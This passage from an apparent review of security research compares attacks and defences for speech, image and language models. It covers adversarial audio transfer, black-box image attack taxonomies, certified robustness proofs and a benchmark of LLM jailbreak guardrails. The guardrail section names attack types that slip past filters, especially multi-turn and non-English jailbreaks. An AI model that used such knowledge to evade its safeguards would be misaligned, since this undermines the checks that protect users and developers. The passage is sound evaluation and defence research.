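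The paper applies the scheme to 18 published attacks and uses correspondence with the researchers responsible to fill in some of the missing details. Half of the attacks needed white-box knowledge. Thirteen entries have no query count because the original papers did not give one. The researchers behind ten attacks said they had not tested transfer and did not expect it. Only one attack worked over a telephone line, and it could corrupt a transcription but not choose the new text.

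Signal-processing attacks came out best, needing at most 15 queries and a few seconds, while some of the others took 18 or 32 hours to prepare. The two signal-processing attacks in the table are earlier work by Abdullah, Traynor and others, so the authors were judging their own methods, though the query and time figures are hard to dispute.

One weakness of the scheme is that it treats the model's task and its training data as a single item of knowledge, and counts an attacker who has part of an item as having all of it. As a result, two attackers can both be "black-box" even if one has a thousand hours of similar recordings and the other has none.

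### No transfers in 17,243 attempts

To test transferability, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, on a public collection of English audiobooks. The copies had the same architecture, settings and training data, and differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each had a word error rate of 8% (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken). An attacker with a model this similar to the target is much better placed than any real attacker, so a failure to transfer is stronger evidence against transferability.

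They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and chose 11 phrases for the attacker, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which alters a recording step by step until the model transcribes it as the chosen phrase, while trying to keep the added noise quiet. This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with faint changes and some with louder ones. When they tested each recording on the other copies, the chosen phrase never appeared, even among the ten most probable transcriptions.

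Training the target with the same random seed as the attacker's copy made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, which do not repeat a long training run exactly, so even these supposedly identical models end up with different decision boundaries.

They repeated the test with projected gradient descent, a standard image attack that can keep going until the attacker's own model is more than 90% confident in the wrong answer. Again, no recording transferred, so the result doesn't depend on the number of recordings, which is unclear. The text gives 250,000. The table gives a total of 239,968, which leaves out "open the door", but its rows add up to 304,261.

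Some attacks did transfer when the attacker sought only a small change in the transcription. When the target was the model's second-ranked transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" instead of "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of attacks transferred with faint changes to the audio and 40% with louder ones. For the third-ranked transcription, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind "almost universally fail" to transfer between speech systems because of some inherent property of speech recognisers. The experiment is careful, but it does not fully support this conclusion. Differences between graphics processors can explain why two copies of a model are not identical, but not why such small differences matter so much more in speech. Researchers train image classifiers on the same hardware, and adversarial images transfer even between quite dissimilar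 models.

Part of the answer may be that the comparison with images was uneven. The speech attacker had to make the system transcribe one exact sentence, whereas in much of the image literature any wrong label counts as a success, which is far easier to achieve.

### Transfer between speech models after all

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an SoK paper that another group was writing at the same time, disputed the finding. It reported that adversarial recordings made on DeepSpeech fooled commercial services, including Microsoft's, even though the group knew nothing about the services' models or training data. The group also put the recordings online for others to try.

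Their explanation was that earlier adversarial recordings contained only weak traces of the target phrase. The second-guess test supports this, since louder changes transferred about six times as often, but the failure of the high-confidence recordings counts somewhat against it. Chen and several co-authors had also worked on CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper, the only two gradient-based attacks listed with any transfer in Abdullah and colleagues' table, so each side had its own methods to defend.

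Abdullah helped to limit this claim a year later, when *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) showed that targeted attacks do transfer between recognisers of a newer kind, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Developers first train these models on large amounts of speech without transcripts, a method called self-supervised learning. Olivier and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and identified this first stage as the main cause of the transfer.

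The 2021 paper had already included a caveat that turned out to be important. CommanderSong's recordings, made for one open-source recogniser, had also worked on a system from the Chinese company iFlytek. The paper speculated that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same public model, meaning it had trained the model a little further on its own data. It suggested that adversarial examples might transfer between a fine-tuned model and its original because fine-tuning barely moves the decision boundaries.

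*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on four current speech recognition models, two of them versions of OpenAI's Whisper, after fine-tuning them for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker downloads the public original, makes adversarial recordings for it and plays them to the private version without querying it first. The added noise has at most about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech. The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, which made the transcripts useless. It still worked on models that had received up to 1,000 hours of further training.

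These attacks spoil a transcript but don't plant a chosen command, so they do not contradict the zeros reported in 2021. But *The Faults in our ASRs* should not reassure the many organisations that now build their recognisers by fine-tuning a public model.

### Three image attackers in one grid

Suya and colleagues gathered 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published or posted between 2014 and 2023. Earlier surveys had grouped such attacks by technique and compared figures that came from incompatible tests. Suya and colleagues grouped them by what the attacker has, along four axes:

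- whether the attacker can query the model before the real attempt;
- what the model returns, which may be only the predicted label, the labels with the highest scores ("top-k"), or a score for every label;
- how closely the attacker's auxiliary data resembles the target's training data (no overlap, partial overlap, or the same distribution);
- whether there is enough of this data to train a useful model.

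Suppose a marketplace website uses an image classifier to block photos of weapons, and three sellers want to get a picture of a knife past it. One seller can upload as many test pictures as she likes but sees only "accepted" or "blocked", and she has no data. She belongs in the top row of the label-only column in the grid below.

Another seller learns that the website rents its classifier from a cloud company, which lets anyone submit pictures and returns the five most likely labels with their scores. He has also downloaded a million product photographs that somewhat resemble the company's training data. His attack falls in the top-scores column, with plenty of partly overlapping data.

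The last seller can't query the classifier, and she gets only one attempt because the website closes an account after a single blocked picture. She knows that the classifier was trained on a famous public dataset, and she can download another model trained on the same data. Suya and colleagues classify an attacker like her by the downloaded model's training data, so they would put her in the "same distribution" category even though she holds no data herself.

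| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or none | studied | studied (seller with unlimited uploads) | one attack | studied |
| No overlap, plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Partial overlap, little | studied | – | – | one attack |
| Partial overlap, plenty | – | – | – (seller with a million photographs) | – |
| Same distribution, little or none | studied (seller with one attempt) | studied | – | studied |
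| Same distribution, plenty | studied | studied | – | studied |

Twelve of the 24 cells contain no attacks. The seller with one attempt falls in the cell with the most attacks, while nobody had written one for the seller with a million photographs. Suya and colleagues point out that the second seller's position is probably the most common in practice, because anyone can collect similar pictures from the internet and hardly anyone can sample from a company's private training data. Commercial services also tend to return only a limited list of top scores, and only one of the 164 attacks was designed for that case.

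The line between "little" and "plenty" of data is vague. Suya and colleagues suggest that data is sufficient if a model trained on it comes within some percentage of the target's accuracy, but they don't specify the percentage. Two researchers could therefore put the same attack in different rows.

### Baselines with the same information

An empty cell might only mean that nobody had tried the attack. Suya and colleagues suspected that the problem was also technical, and tried to fill the top-scores column themselves. The difficulty appears when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. If the attacker wants the knife labeled "umbrella" and the service returns only its best guess, "umbrella" does not appear in the result, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change to the picture has helped.

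The only existing attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, avoids this by starting with a picture of an umbrella and gradually changing it towards the picture of the knife while keeping "umbrella" as the top label. Suya and colleagues applied the same idea to Square Attack, a strong method that changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that help. They allowed up to 100,000 queries and assumed that the service returned one label with its score.

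Their version clearly beat the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both for most of the test, so neither was making good use of the extra information in the score. Using it well should help a lot, because the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that use every score almost always succeed.

The most striking correction concerns ODS-RGF, which Tashiro and colleagues had presented as an advance on Square Attack. ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries, but it also used four substitute models, while Square Attack uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in a simple way. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, sent these to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed.

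| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

Given matching information, the older method needed less than a tenth of the queries of its supposed successor. Its average is presumably so low because many images transferred immediately and needed hardly any queries. The idea also wasn't new, as Suya, Evans and others had published it before ODS-RGF appeared. They therefore had an interest in pointing this out, but the comparison is easy to check and the gap is very large.

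One attack uses Bayesian optimisation to choose every query carefully. The paper introducing it similarly omitted a comparison with RayS, a label-only attack published at the same conference a year earlier. When Suya and colleagues ran both, the Bayesian attack did better with few queries, but RayS used less computing time on the attacker's machine. The better choice depends on whether the attacker cares more about avoiding detection or saving computation. When the attacker could see every score, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures.

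### Time instead of steps

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks by running each one for the same number of steps, typically 10, or 40 when the attacker wants the model to output a particular label. Suya and colleagues object that no attacker cares about the number of steps. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues' study of real incidents, they say attackers want whatever is cheap, effective and easy to automate.

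In one comparison, each of 11 attacks had 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM performs slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both run for 100 steps, but it is nearly twice as fast, so it does better in equal time. Running MIDI-FGSM for longer raised its success rate on one target from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than the slower Admix-FGSM needed for the customary 40 steps.

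The attacks fooled the attacker's own models almost immediately, long before they worked well on the target, so an attacker who stopped at that point would stop too early. But on an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even as results on the attacker's own models kept improving. Suya and colleagues found no reliable signal for when to stop and left this as an open problem.

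They also criticize easy tests. When any wrong label counts as a success and the target has no defence, almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, so the ranking is meaningless. In one such test, Square Attack's first query, which is just random noise, succeeded on about 35% of the images. Halving the permitted change to each pixel brought some attacks' success rates below 60%, and against a target with adversarial training, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. SMIMI-FGSM was the best attack in most of the hard tests but lost to two others in one, so a single hard test isn't enough.

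### What each paper leaves out of a realistic attacker

Both papers aim to replace the all-knowing attacker with a realistic one, but the attackers they describe are quite different. In the speech paper, the attacker knows little about the system, may have to pay for each query, and has to get a sound across a room or over a telephone line. In the image paper, the attacker sends files straight to the model and can use pictures and ready-made models from the internet.

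Each scheme lacks an axis that the other has. The image grid omits the camera, the printer and bad lighting, which amounts to assuming that the classifier always receives the image unaltered, the equivalent of a perfect audio file. The speech scheme leaves out the attacker's data and pretrained models. This turned out to be the more serious gap, because public pretrained models made it easy to transfer attacks between speech systems.

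The two papers also criticize comparisons between attacks for different reasons. Abdullah and colleagues complain that papers on white-box attacks generally leave out the number of queries and the preparation time, so a reader cannot tell what advantage a new attack has over older ones. Suya and colleagues had more complete figures, and they object to ranking attackers with unequal information against each other.

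The speech paper found that nobody had used signal processing to hide a chosen command in clean-sounding audio, and that no defence existed for telephone lines. It also reported no known poisoning or privacy attacks on speech systems. The image paper found no attacks designed for cases where the model returns only its top scores, or where the attacker has plentiful but imperfect data.

### Objections

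Both groups tested a narrow set of models. The zeros in the speech paper come from one architecture, two attack methods and 98 English recordings, and later work showed that the result did not hold for other kinds of model. The experiment is still valid, but its results don't support the general claim about speech recognisers.

Suya and colleagues tested transfer on only 100 images, using substitutes closely related to the main targets (DenseNet-121 for DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 for ResNet-101, VGG-16 for VGG-19). The substitutes and targets were all trained on the same public dataset. These tests therefore fall in the cell of the grid that Suya and colleagues criticised the field for concentrating on. Success rates would probably be lower for an attacker without such similar models and data. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a new attack beats an old one, and the Hybrid-Square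 result used the same set-up as the original paper.

Another difficulty is that the time limit depends on hardware. Thirty minutes on the 2017 graphics card that Suya and colleagues used allows a different amount of computation than thirty minutes on another card, whereas a limit of 40 steps is the same on any machine. They acknowledge that both measures have merits, and reporting both would take researchers very little extra work.

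Security researchers have a more basic objection to the whole enterprise. They usually design against the strongest plausible attacker, because a defence that works only against a poorly informed one may fail when secrets leak or attackers improve. For example, because transfer seemed so difficult, the speech paper advised researchers to concentrate on defences against attacks that already worked without access to the model, such as signal-processing attacks. Anyone who followed this advice and neglected gradient-based attacks would have been poorly prepared for the pretrained models that came soon afterwards.

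The reply is that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker, but that this attacker is a poor guide to which dangers are urgent today. Suya and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because they evaluate attacks and say little about defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 34.4 attack papers for every defence paper among the works they cite.

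Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for every small change to a recording. This is hard for a speech recogniser, and in Nafez and colleagues' tests the error rate stayed too high for practical use. They instead trained on adversarial recordings made for the public model from which theirs was derived, since their attacker would use those, and added a penalty when such recordings shifted the network's internal representation. This defence was much more effective.

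Then they considered an attacker who knows about the defence, applies the same training to the public model using his own data, and makes adversarial recordings against the retrained model. The defence gave only limited protection against this attacker. They had to add training examples that combine the gradients of the public and private models, which made the system somewhat weaker against the simpler attacker. The full method reduces the average word error rate under the original attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 16.4% for unmodified recordings.

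## Defences compared on common tests: certified robustness and language-model guardrails

Nafez and colleagues could measure how well their speech recogniser withstood the attacks they tried, but not how well it would withstand attacks not yet invented. Defences for image classifiers have the same weakness, and many failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

Two SoK papers focus on defences and run many of them on the same tests. *Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2023) covers methods that prove a classifier's answer cannot change under small alterations to the input. *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers guardrails, which are filters around a language model that block harmful requests or replies. Li and colleagues draw on mathematical proofs as well as experiments, while Wang and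 colleagues rely on test scores alone. Papers with this focus are unusual. Of the sixteen SoK papers on AI security that Zhang examined, eleven cite more work on attacks than on defences.

### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign", and an attacker who knows everything about the classifier may alter the photograph by at most ε. Researchers measure the alteration in three main ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

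The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label, such as "stop sign", minus its score for some other label. A verifier tries to find the smallest margin that any permitted alteration could produce. If this minimum is positive for every other label, no permitted alteration can change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the verifier can prove this.

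Li and colleagues classify verifiers by the two kinds of mistake they can make. A complete verifier fails to certify an image only when an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may also fail to certify a safe image because it underestimates the smallest margin. A deterministic verifier never certifies an unsafe image, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, usually 0.1%. Nobody has built a verifier that is both complete and probabilistic.

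### Three ways to verify a very small network

A made-up network with one input and two neurons can show how the main deterministic methods differ. The input x is normally 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron applies ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron receives x and the other −x. The margin is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs.

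**Interval bound propagation** computes the range of each neuron separately. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the margin could be as low as 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the method cannot certify robustness. This estimate is too pessimistic because x cannot be positive and negative at once, so the two neurons can never both output 1.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases. When x is positive, only one neuron is active and the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The negative case is symmetric. The method therefore certifies the input, and it is complete because it covers every case exactly.

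**Linear relaxation** replaces each neuron's bent curve with straight lines that enclose it. On this range, a neuron with input z outputs at most (z + 1)/2. The two outputs therefore sum to at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the method certifies the input without splitting anything. The bound is exact in this example, but in a deep network some slack accumulates with each layer.

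Splitting into cases is easy for two neurons, but the number of cases can double with every neuron added. Complete verification is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, verification tools do much better. α-β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that won the annual verification contest in 2021 and 2022, can handle about 10,000 neurons in six or so layers. If the network was trained with verification in mind, it can handle about 100,000 neurons within minutes, which is a moderate size for a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

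Linear relaxation saves time but gives looser estimates. Its most precise single-neuron form still needs hours or days for one CIFAR-10 image, and the largest perturbation it can certify is typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the true limit. Faster forms can handle larger networks but prove nothing useful beyond about ten layers. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scalability and tightness. Part of it is proven, since no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true limit unless P = NP, which hardly anyone expects.

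Another family of methods bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin falls by at most L per unit of distance, a prediction with margin m is safe up to a distance of m/L. The usual way to bound L is to multiply together a bound for each layer, but for an ordinary network the product is too large to be useful. Some designers therefore build layers whose bound is 1.

### Randomized smoothing

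Unlike these methods, randomized smoothing can certify networks of the size used on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for it under ℓ2 changes, where earlier guarantees had been loose.

The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and uses the network to label the noisy image. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network.

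Suppose the network classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "stop sign", where p is more than a half, and the attacker then moves the image by a distance r. How far can that share fall?

1. The noise is the same in every direction, so only the direction of the attacker's move matters. Let t be a noisy copy's position along that direction. Before the move, t follows a bell curve centred on 0, and afterwards the same curve centred on r.
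2. Nothing is known about the network except p, so the proof has to assume the worst. The worst network makes its mistakes on the copies that the move makes relatively more common, which are those with the largest t. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement is worse. Such a network is right whenever t is below some cut-off c.
3. The cut-off has to agree with the share p. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, then Φ(c/σ) = p, and so c = σΦ⁻¹(p).
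4. After the move, the network is right with probability Φ((c − r)/σ). This is more than a half as long as r is less than c.

The vote is therefore safe up to the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The full guarantee also uses the runner-up label's share of the vote. The simpler formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to one label.

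An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one colour value of one pixel by 64% of its range. But an ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 such values, and an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only 0.64/√150,000, which is less than half a step of brightness. On a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the same distance allows about three steps. This is why smoothing gives weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attackers on large images. Several groups have proved that any certificate that uses only the shares of the labels has this weakness.

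The certified radius also shrinks because p has to be estimated from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified correctly, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. Even if all 1,000 are correct, the certified radius at this noise level is at most about 1.23. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, so p falls and the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

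Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against any change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. They reported that no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Verifiers can prove almost nothing about large networks trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues divide the training methods that help into three groups. Regularization penalises properties that make verification difficult, such as a large Lipschitz constant. Relaxation-based training trains the network to improve the verifier's pessimistic estimate of its robustness. Augmentation trains the network on altered images, such as the noisy ones used in randomized smoothing.

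Interval bound propagation is the crudest of the methods above, but on networks trained for it, it comes close to the best results of any linear relaxation. Some researchers suspect this is because its bounds, though loose, vary more smoothly and are therefore easier to train against.

A network trained for one verifier usually scores badly with another. For example, a network trained for smoothing copes well with noise but may be nearly impossible for linear relaxation to analyse. A low certified score can therefore mean that the network is fragile, that the verifier is too loose, or that the network was trained for a different verifier. Anyone comparing certified scores from different papers needs to know which verifier each paper used, which is a good reason for a common test platform.

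### More than twenty methods on one platform

Li and colleagues wrote a toolbox covering over 20 verification and training methods. They ran the deterministic verifiers on the same set of networks of different sizes. They compared smoothing methods separately, by the best result from training and verification combined, because a probabilistic certificate is not quite equivalent to a deterministic one.

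Complete verifiers were the best choice on small networks but too slow on larger ones. There, linear relaxation usually did best, although the accuracy it certified was well below the networks' accuracy under PGD, a strong attack. Methods based on semidefinite programming are tight in theory but generally took too long. Among the smoothing methods, the Neyman–Pearson approach gave the best certificates against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, and adversarial training usually produced the best networks to use with it.

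They also compiled a leaderboard, which has a different basis. It lists the best certified accuracy that peer-reviewed papers had reported by 1 August 2022, so those scores come from the original papers. A selection of the top entries:

| Images | Permitted change | Best certified accuracy | Verification method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93.20% | layers with a small L |
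| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 68.2% | smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.06% | layers with a small L |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 81% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 38.2% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | 30.4% | smoothing |

The result on digits is impressive, because a change of 0.5 would turn any picture into uniform grey. The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is much less impressive. Ordinary classifiers get over 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the best empirical defences, which come with no proof, still got over 65% right under strong attacks of that size. The gap between 65% and 40% is due partly to real weaknesses in the networks and partly to loose proofs. Because the two figures come from different networks, we cannot tell how much each contributes.

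Certified accuracy in 2026 is harder to judge because this table is four years old. The best indication comes from *CTBench*, a benchmark paper on deterministic certified training presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It reports that earlier papers had compared methods using different training schedules, different verifiers and poorly tuned settings. After systematic tuning under equal conditions, almost all the methods beat their published scores, by margins as large as the improvements that new methods had claimed. The deterministic entries in the 2022 table are therefore best read as minimum figures for those methods. Scale remains a problem, and in 2026 Zhang still gave certified robustness as an example of guarantees that hold for small models but do not extend cleanly to realistic ones, although Zhang's source was the 2023 paper.

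### Filters around a language model

Li and colleagues recommended extending certification to large language models, among other systems. Wang and colleagues show how differently people defend these models in practice. A guardrail adds a separate check against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak then succeeds only if the guardrail lets it through and the model also gives a harmful answer.

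The paper classifies 45 guardrails along six dimensions, which amount to questions a pharmacy might ask a supplier when adding a guardrail to its chatbot.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| When does it act? | on the request, during the model's computation, or on the reply |
| How does it decide? | fixed rules, a statistical classifier, or another language model |
| How much does it examine? | single words, a whole message, or the conversation |
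| Does it alter the text? | static guardrails judge it unaltered, dynamic ones alter it first |
| What access does it need? | some need the model's internals, others work with a closed model |
| Can it explain its decision? | yes or no |

Guardrails that act during the computation are nearly all classifiers that read the model's internal state, so customers who rent a closed model can't use them. Guardrails that use another language model can explain their decisions, but they need more memory.

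Wang and colleagues measure security in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer out of the whole system, and the pass rate is the share that get past the guardrail. They measure overhead as the added delay and graphics memory. They measure usefulness by the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. For example, a crude filter may refuse to tell a pharmacy customer which two medicines are dangerous together, though the customer has a good reason to ask.

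### Thirteen configurations against nine attacks

The comparison covers nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, for a total of thirteen configurations. The guardrails protected two open models, Vicuna-13b and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The nine attacks fall into five categories: prompts written by hand, prompts found by automatic search, prompts written by another language model, disguised requests, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The harmless requests were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 that merely look harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

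| Guardrail | Attack success, Llama-3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Pass rate, Llama-3 | Overall rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23.7% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 59.7% | 1 |
| Llama Guard, on replies | 22.5% | 50.3% | 22.5% | 2 |
| SelfDefend, judging intent | 15.0% | 19.9% | 36.1% | 3 |
| Perplexity Filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 95.8% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 49.0% | 12 |
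| GuardReasoner, on requests | 13.5% | 15.6% | 28.0% | 13 |

GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, was the best at blocking attacks on both models, but it used the most memory and was among the slowest. Most of the others added no more than half a second of delay. Filters on requests can even save time, because the model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. Filters on replies can run only after the model finishes, but they block fewer harmless requests. For example, WildGuard wrongly blocked over 10% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests when it read only the request, and under 5% when it also read the reply. One version of SelfDefend wrongly blocked 22.1% of those requests, the highest rate of any filter.

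The averages hide large differences between attacks. One attack spread over several turns succeeded 91% of the time against unprotected Llama-3 and more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen configurations. GuardReasoner hardly ever stopped this attack, which accounts for about three quarters of its 13.5% average. Without it, GuardReasoner would have let through under 4% of the attacks, compared with 15% for the unprotected model.

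Wang and colleagues conclude that conversation-level guardrails are not ready for attacks of this kind. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they count a guardrail as conversation-level if it reads a request together with the reply, although by their own definition it should consider the whole conversation history.

SmoothLLM, which resembles randomized smoothing, makes several randomly altered copies of a request and takes a vote on the model's answers. On Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no guardrail. The paper's explanation is that random character changes mainly disrupt one type of prompt found by automatic search. That would explain why SmoothLLM didn't help, but not why it did harm. Nearly all the increase comes from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Without that attack, the averages are nearly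 equal, at 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no guardrail.

Attack success rates also depend on how often the model itself refuses. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali, but only 4.4% succeeded against Llama-3, the same as without a guardrail. On Vicuna, which refuses less often, 25.4% succeeded.

The guardrails did worse outside the task they were designed for. On 203 examples of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, the guardrails based on language models still worked as filters but caught only a modest share of the attacks.

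### A composite score that rewards doing nothing

Wang and colleagues calculated the overall rank in the table by scaling five measures (attack success, pass rate, delay, memory and false positives) from 0 for the worst configuration to 1 for the best, then averaging them. Prompt Guard ranks first with a score of about 0.83, although it lets through 59.7% of attacks. GuardReasoner's version for requests protects the model best but ranks last, with about 0.51.

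Using no guardrail would earn full marks on three of the five measures, because it causes no delay, takes up no memory and never blocks a harmless request. With its score for attack success added, it would average about 0.68 and rank seventh, ahead of seven of the real configurations. The Perplexity Filter outranks GuardReasoner for the same reason, even though it lets through 95.8% of attacks.

A further problem is that the pass rate favours the filters on replies in the ranking. For a filter on requests, it counts every attack the filter lets through, including those the model then refuses. For the filters on replies, the pass rate equals the success rate in every result, so attacks that the model refuses do not count against them.

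Wang and colleagues say that no guardrail is best at everything and that the choice depends on the circumstances. Several of them also developed SelfDefend, which ranks third and which they describe as balanced. Its scores follow from the published numbers, so there is no sign of favouritism, but the separate measures are more useful to readers than the composite score.

### What a proof and a test score entitle a reader to believe

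Both papers define security by the worst an attacker could do. In the certification work, this is the smallest margin over all permitted changes to an image. Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the highest probability of a harmful answer over all possible prompts. Verifiers bound the worst case without trying every change. Guardrail tests measure how many of a few thousand prompts work, and a better attacker may always find a prompt that works more often.

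A certified accuracy of 40% is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and an attack success rate of 13.5% is a lower bound on the damage attacks can do. Zhang points out that a claim for a defence is implicitly universal, while a claim for an attack only has to be true once. Certificates are the only evidence in either paper that is universal in this way. In their description of the leaderboard's code, Li and colleagues promise a bound that "no existing or future attacks" can break, and in their conference slides they raise the question "Ending Arm Race?" about certification.

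A robustness certificate covers one image, one classifier and one kind of change. Rotating a stop sign or putting a sticker on it falls outside an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, though researchers have extended the methods to rotations and patches with separate proofs. Certified accuracy is also measured on a set of test images, which the photographs a car takes on the road may not resemble. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also fail on a real computer. Zombori and colleagues, and separately Jia and Rinard, found that rounding errors made some complete verifiers certify networks wrongly, and that an attacker could exploit this.

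Test scores mean more when the testers have tried hard to break the defence. On small and medium image classifiers, where researchers can both attack and verify, Li and colleagues found that the empirical defences ranked in the same order under strong attacks as under verification. This is good evidence that a careful test can rank defences correctly, even if it gets their level of robustness wrong. There is no similar check for guardrails. Six of the nine attacks used prompts that were not adjusted to the guardrail. The other three adjusted their prompts as they went, which Wang and colleagues call adaptive, but this is a weaker test than an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence.

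Proving that a guardrail is robust would first require a precise definition of the property to prove. A computer can check that no pixel changes by more than 8/255, whereas "harmful" in these tests means that GPT-4o gave the answer a 5. Some researchers have proved narrower properties. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* introduced erase-and-check, one of the 45 guardrails, but Wang and colleagues did not include it among the nine they tested.

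### When nobody updates the leaderboard

The two SoK papers' tables lose their value in different ways. The certified leaderboard stops nine months before the paper appeared at the symposium in May 2023, and the copy in the proceedings will not change.

A network that had 40.06% certified accuracy in 2022 still has it, unless someone finds an error in the verifier or the proof. Later work can only show that other networks, or better-tuned versions of the same method, do better. An out-of-date certified leaderboard therefore understates the best certified accuracy available. Someone who relies on it may pick a method that is no longer the best, but the guarantee will still hold.

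An old test score overstates how safe a system is, because new attacks appear after the test. A guardrail that stopped 86% of the attacks of 2025 may stop a much smaller share of next year's, even if the guardrail has not changed.

The composite score is also hard to extend, because each score depends on the best and worst configurations in the comparison. Removing SmoothLLM would lower Prompt Guard's score for attack success from 0.83 to 0.73, although Prompt Guard itself would be unchanged. Adding a very good or very bad configuration would also shift all the other scores.

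Both groups published their code, which is likely to be useful for longer than the rankings. Others can rerun the comparisons with new methods for as long as the software works. Our pharmacy would do better to run the guardrail tests on its own chatbot than to read the table, because the success rate with Prompt Guard was twice as high on Vicuna as on Llama-3.

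## Privacy attacks defined as games

Privacy attacks are easier to define than harmful answers, because a record either was in a model's training data or was not. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) uses games, a way of writing such definitions borrowed from cryptography, to organize the research on what models reveal about their training data. David Evans had led the 2008 workshop on the science of security, and most of his coauthors worked at Microsoft.

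### One name for several attacks

In 2016 Wu and colleagues were the first to formally define attribute inference, an attack in which someone who has part of a person's record uses the model to fill in the rest. They called the attack "model inversion", but in 2021 another group used that name for an attack on anyone in the population, whether or not the person's record was in the training data.

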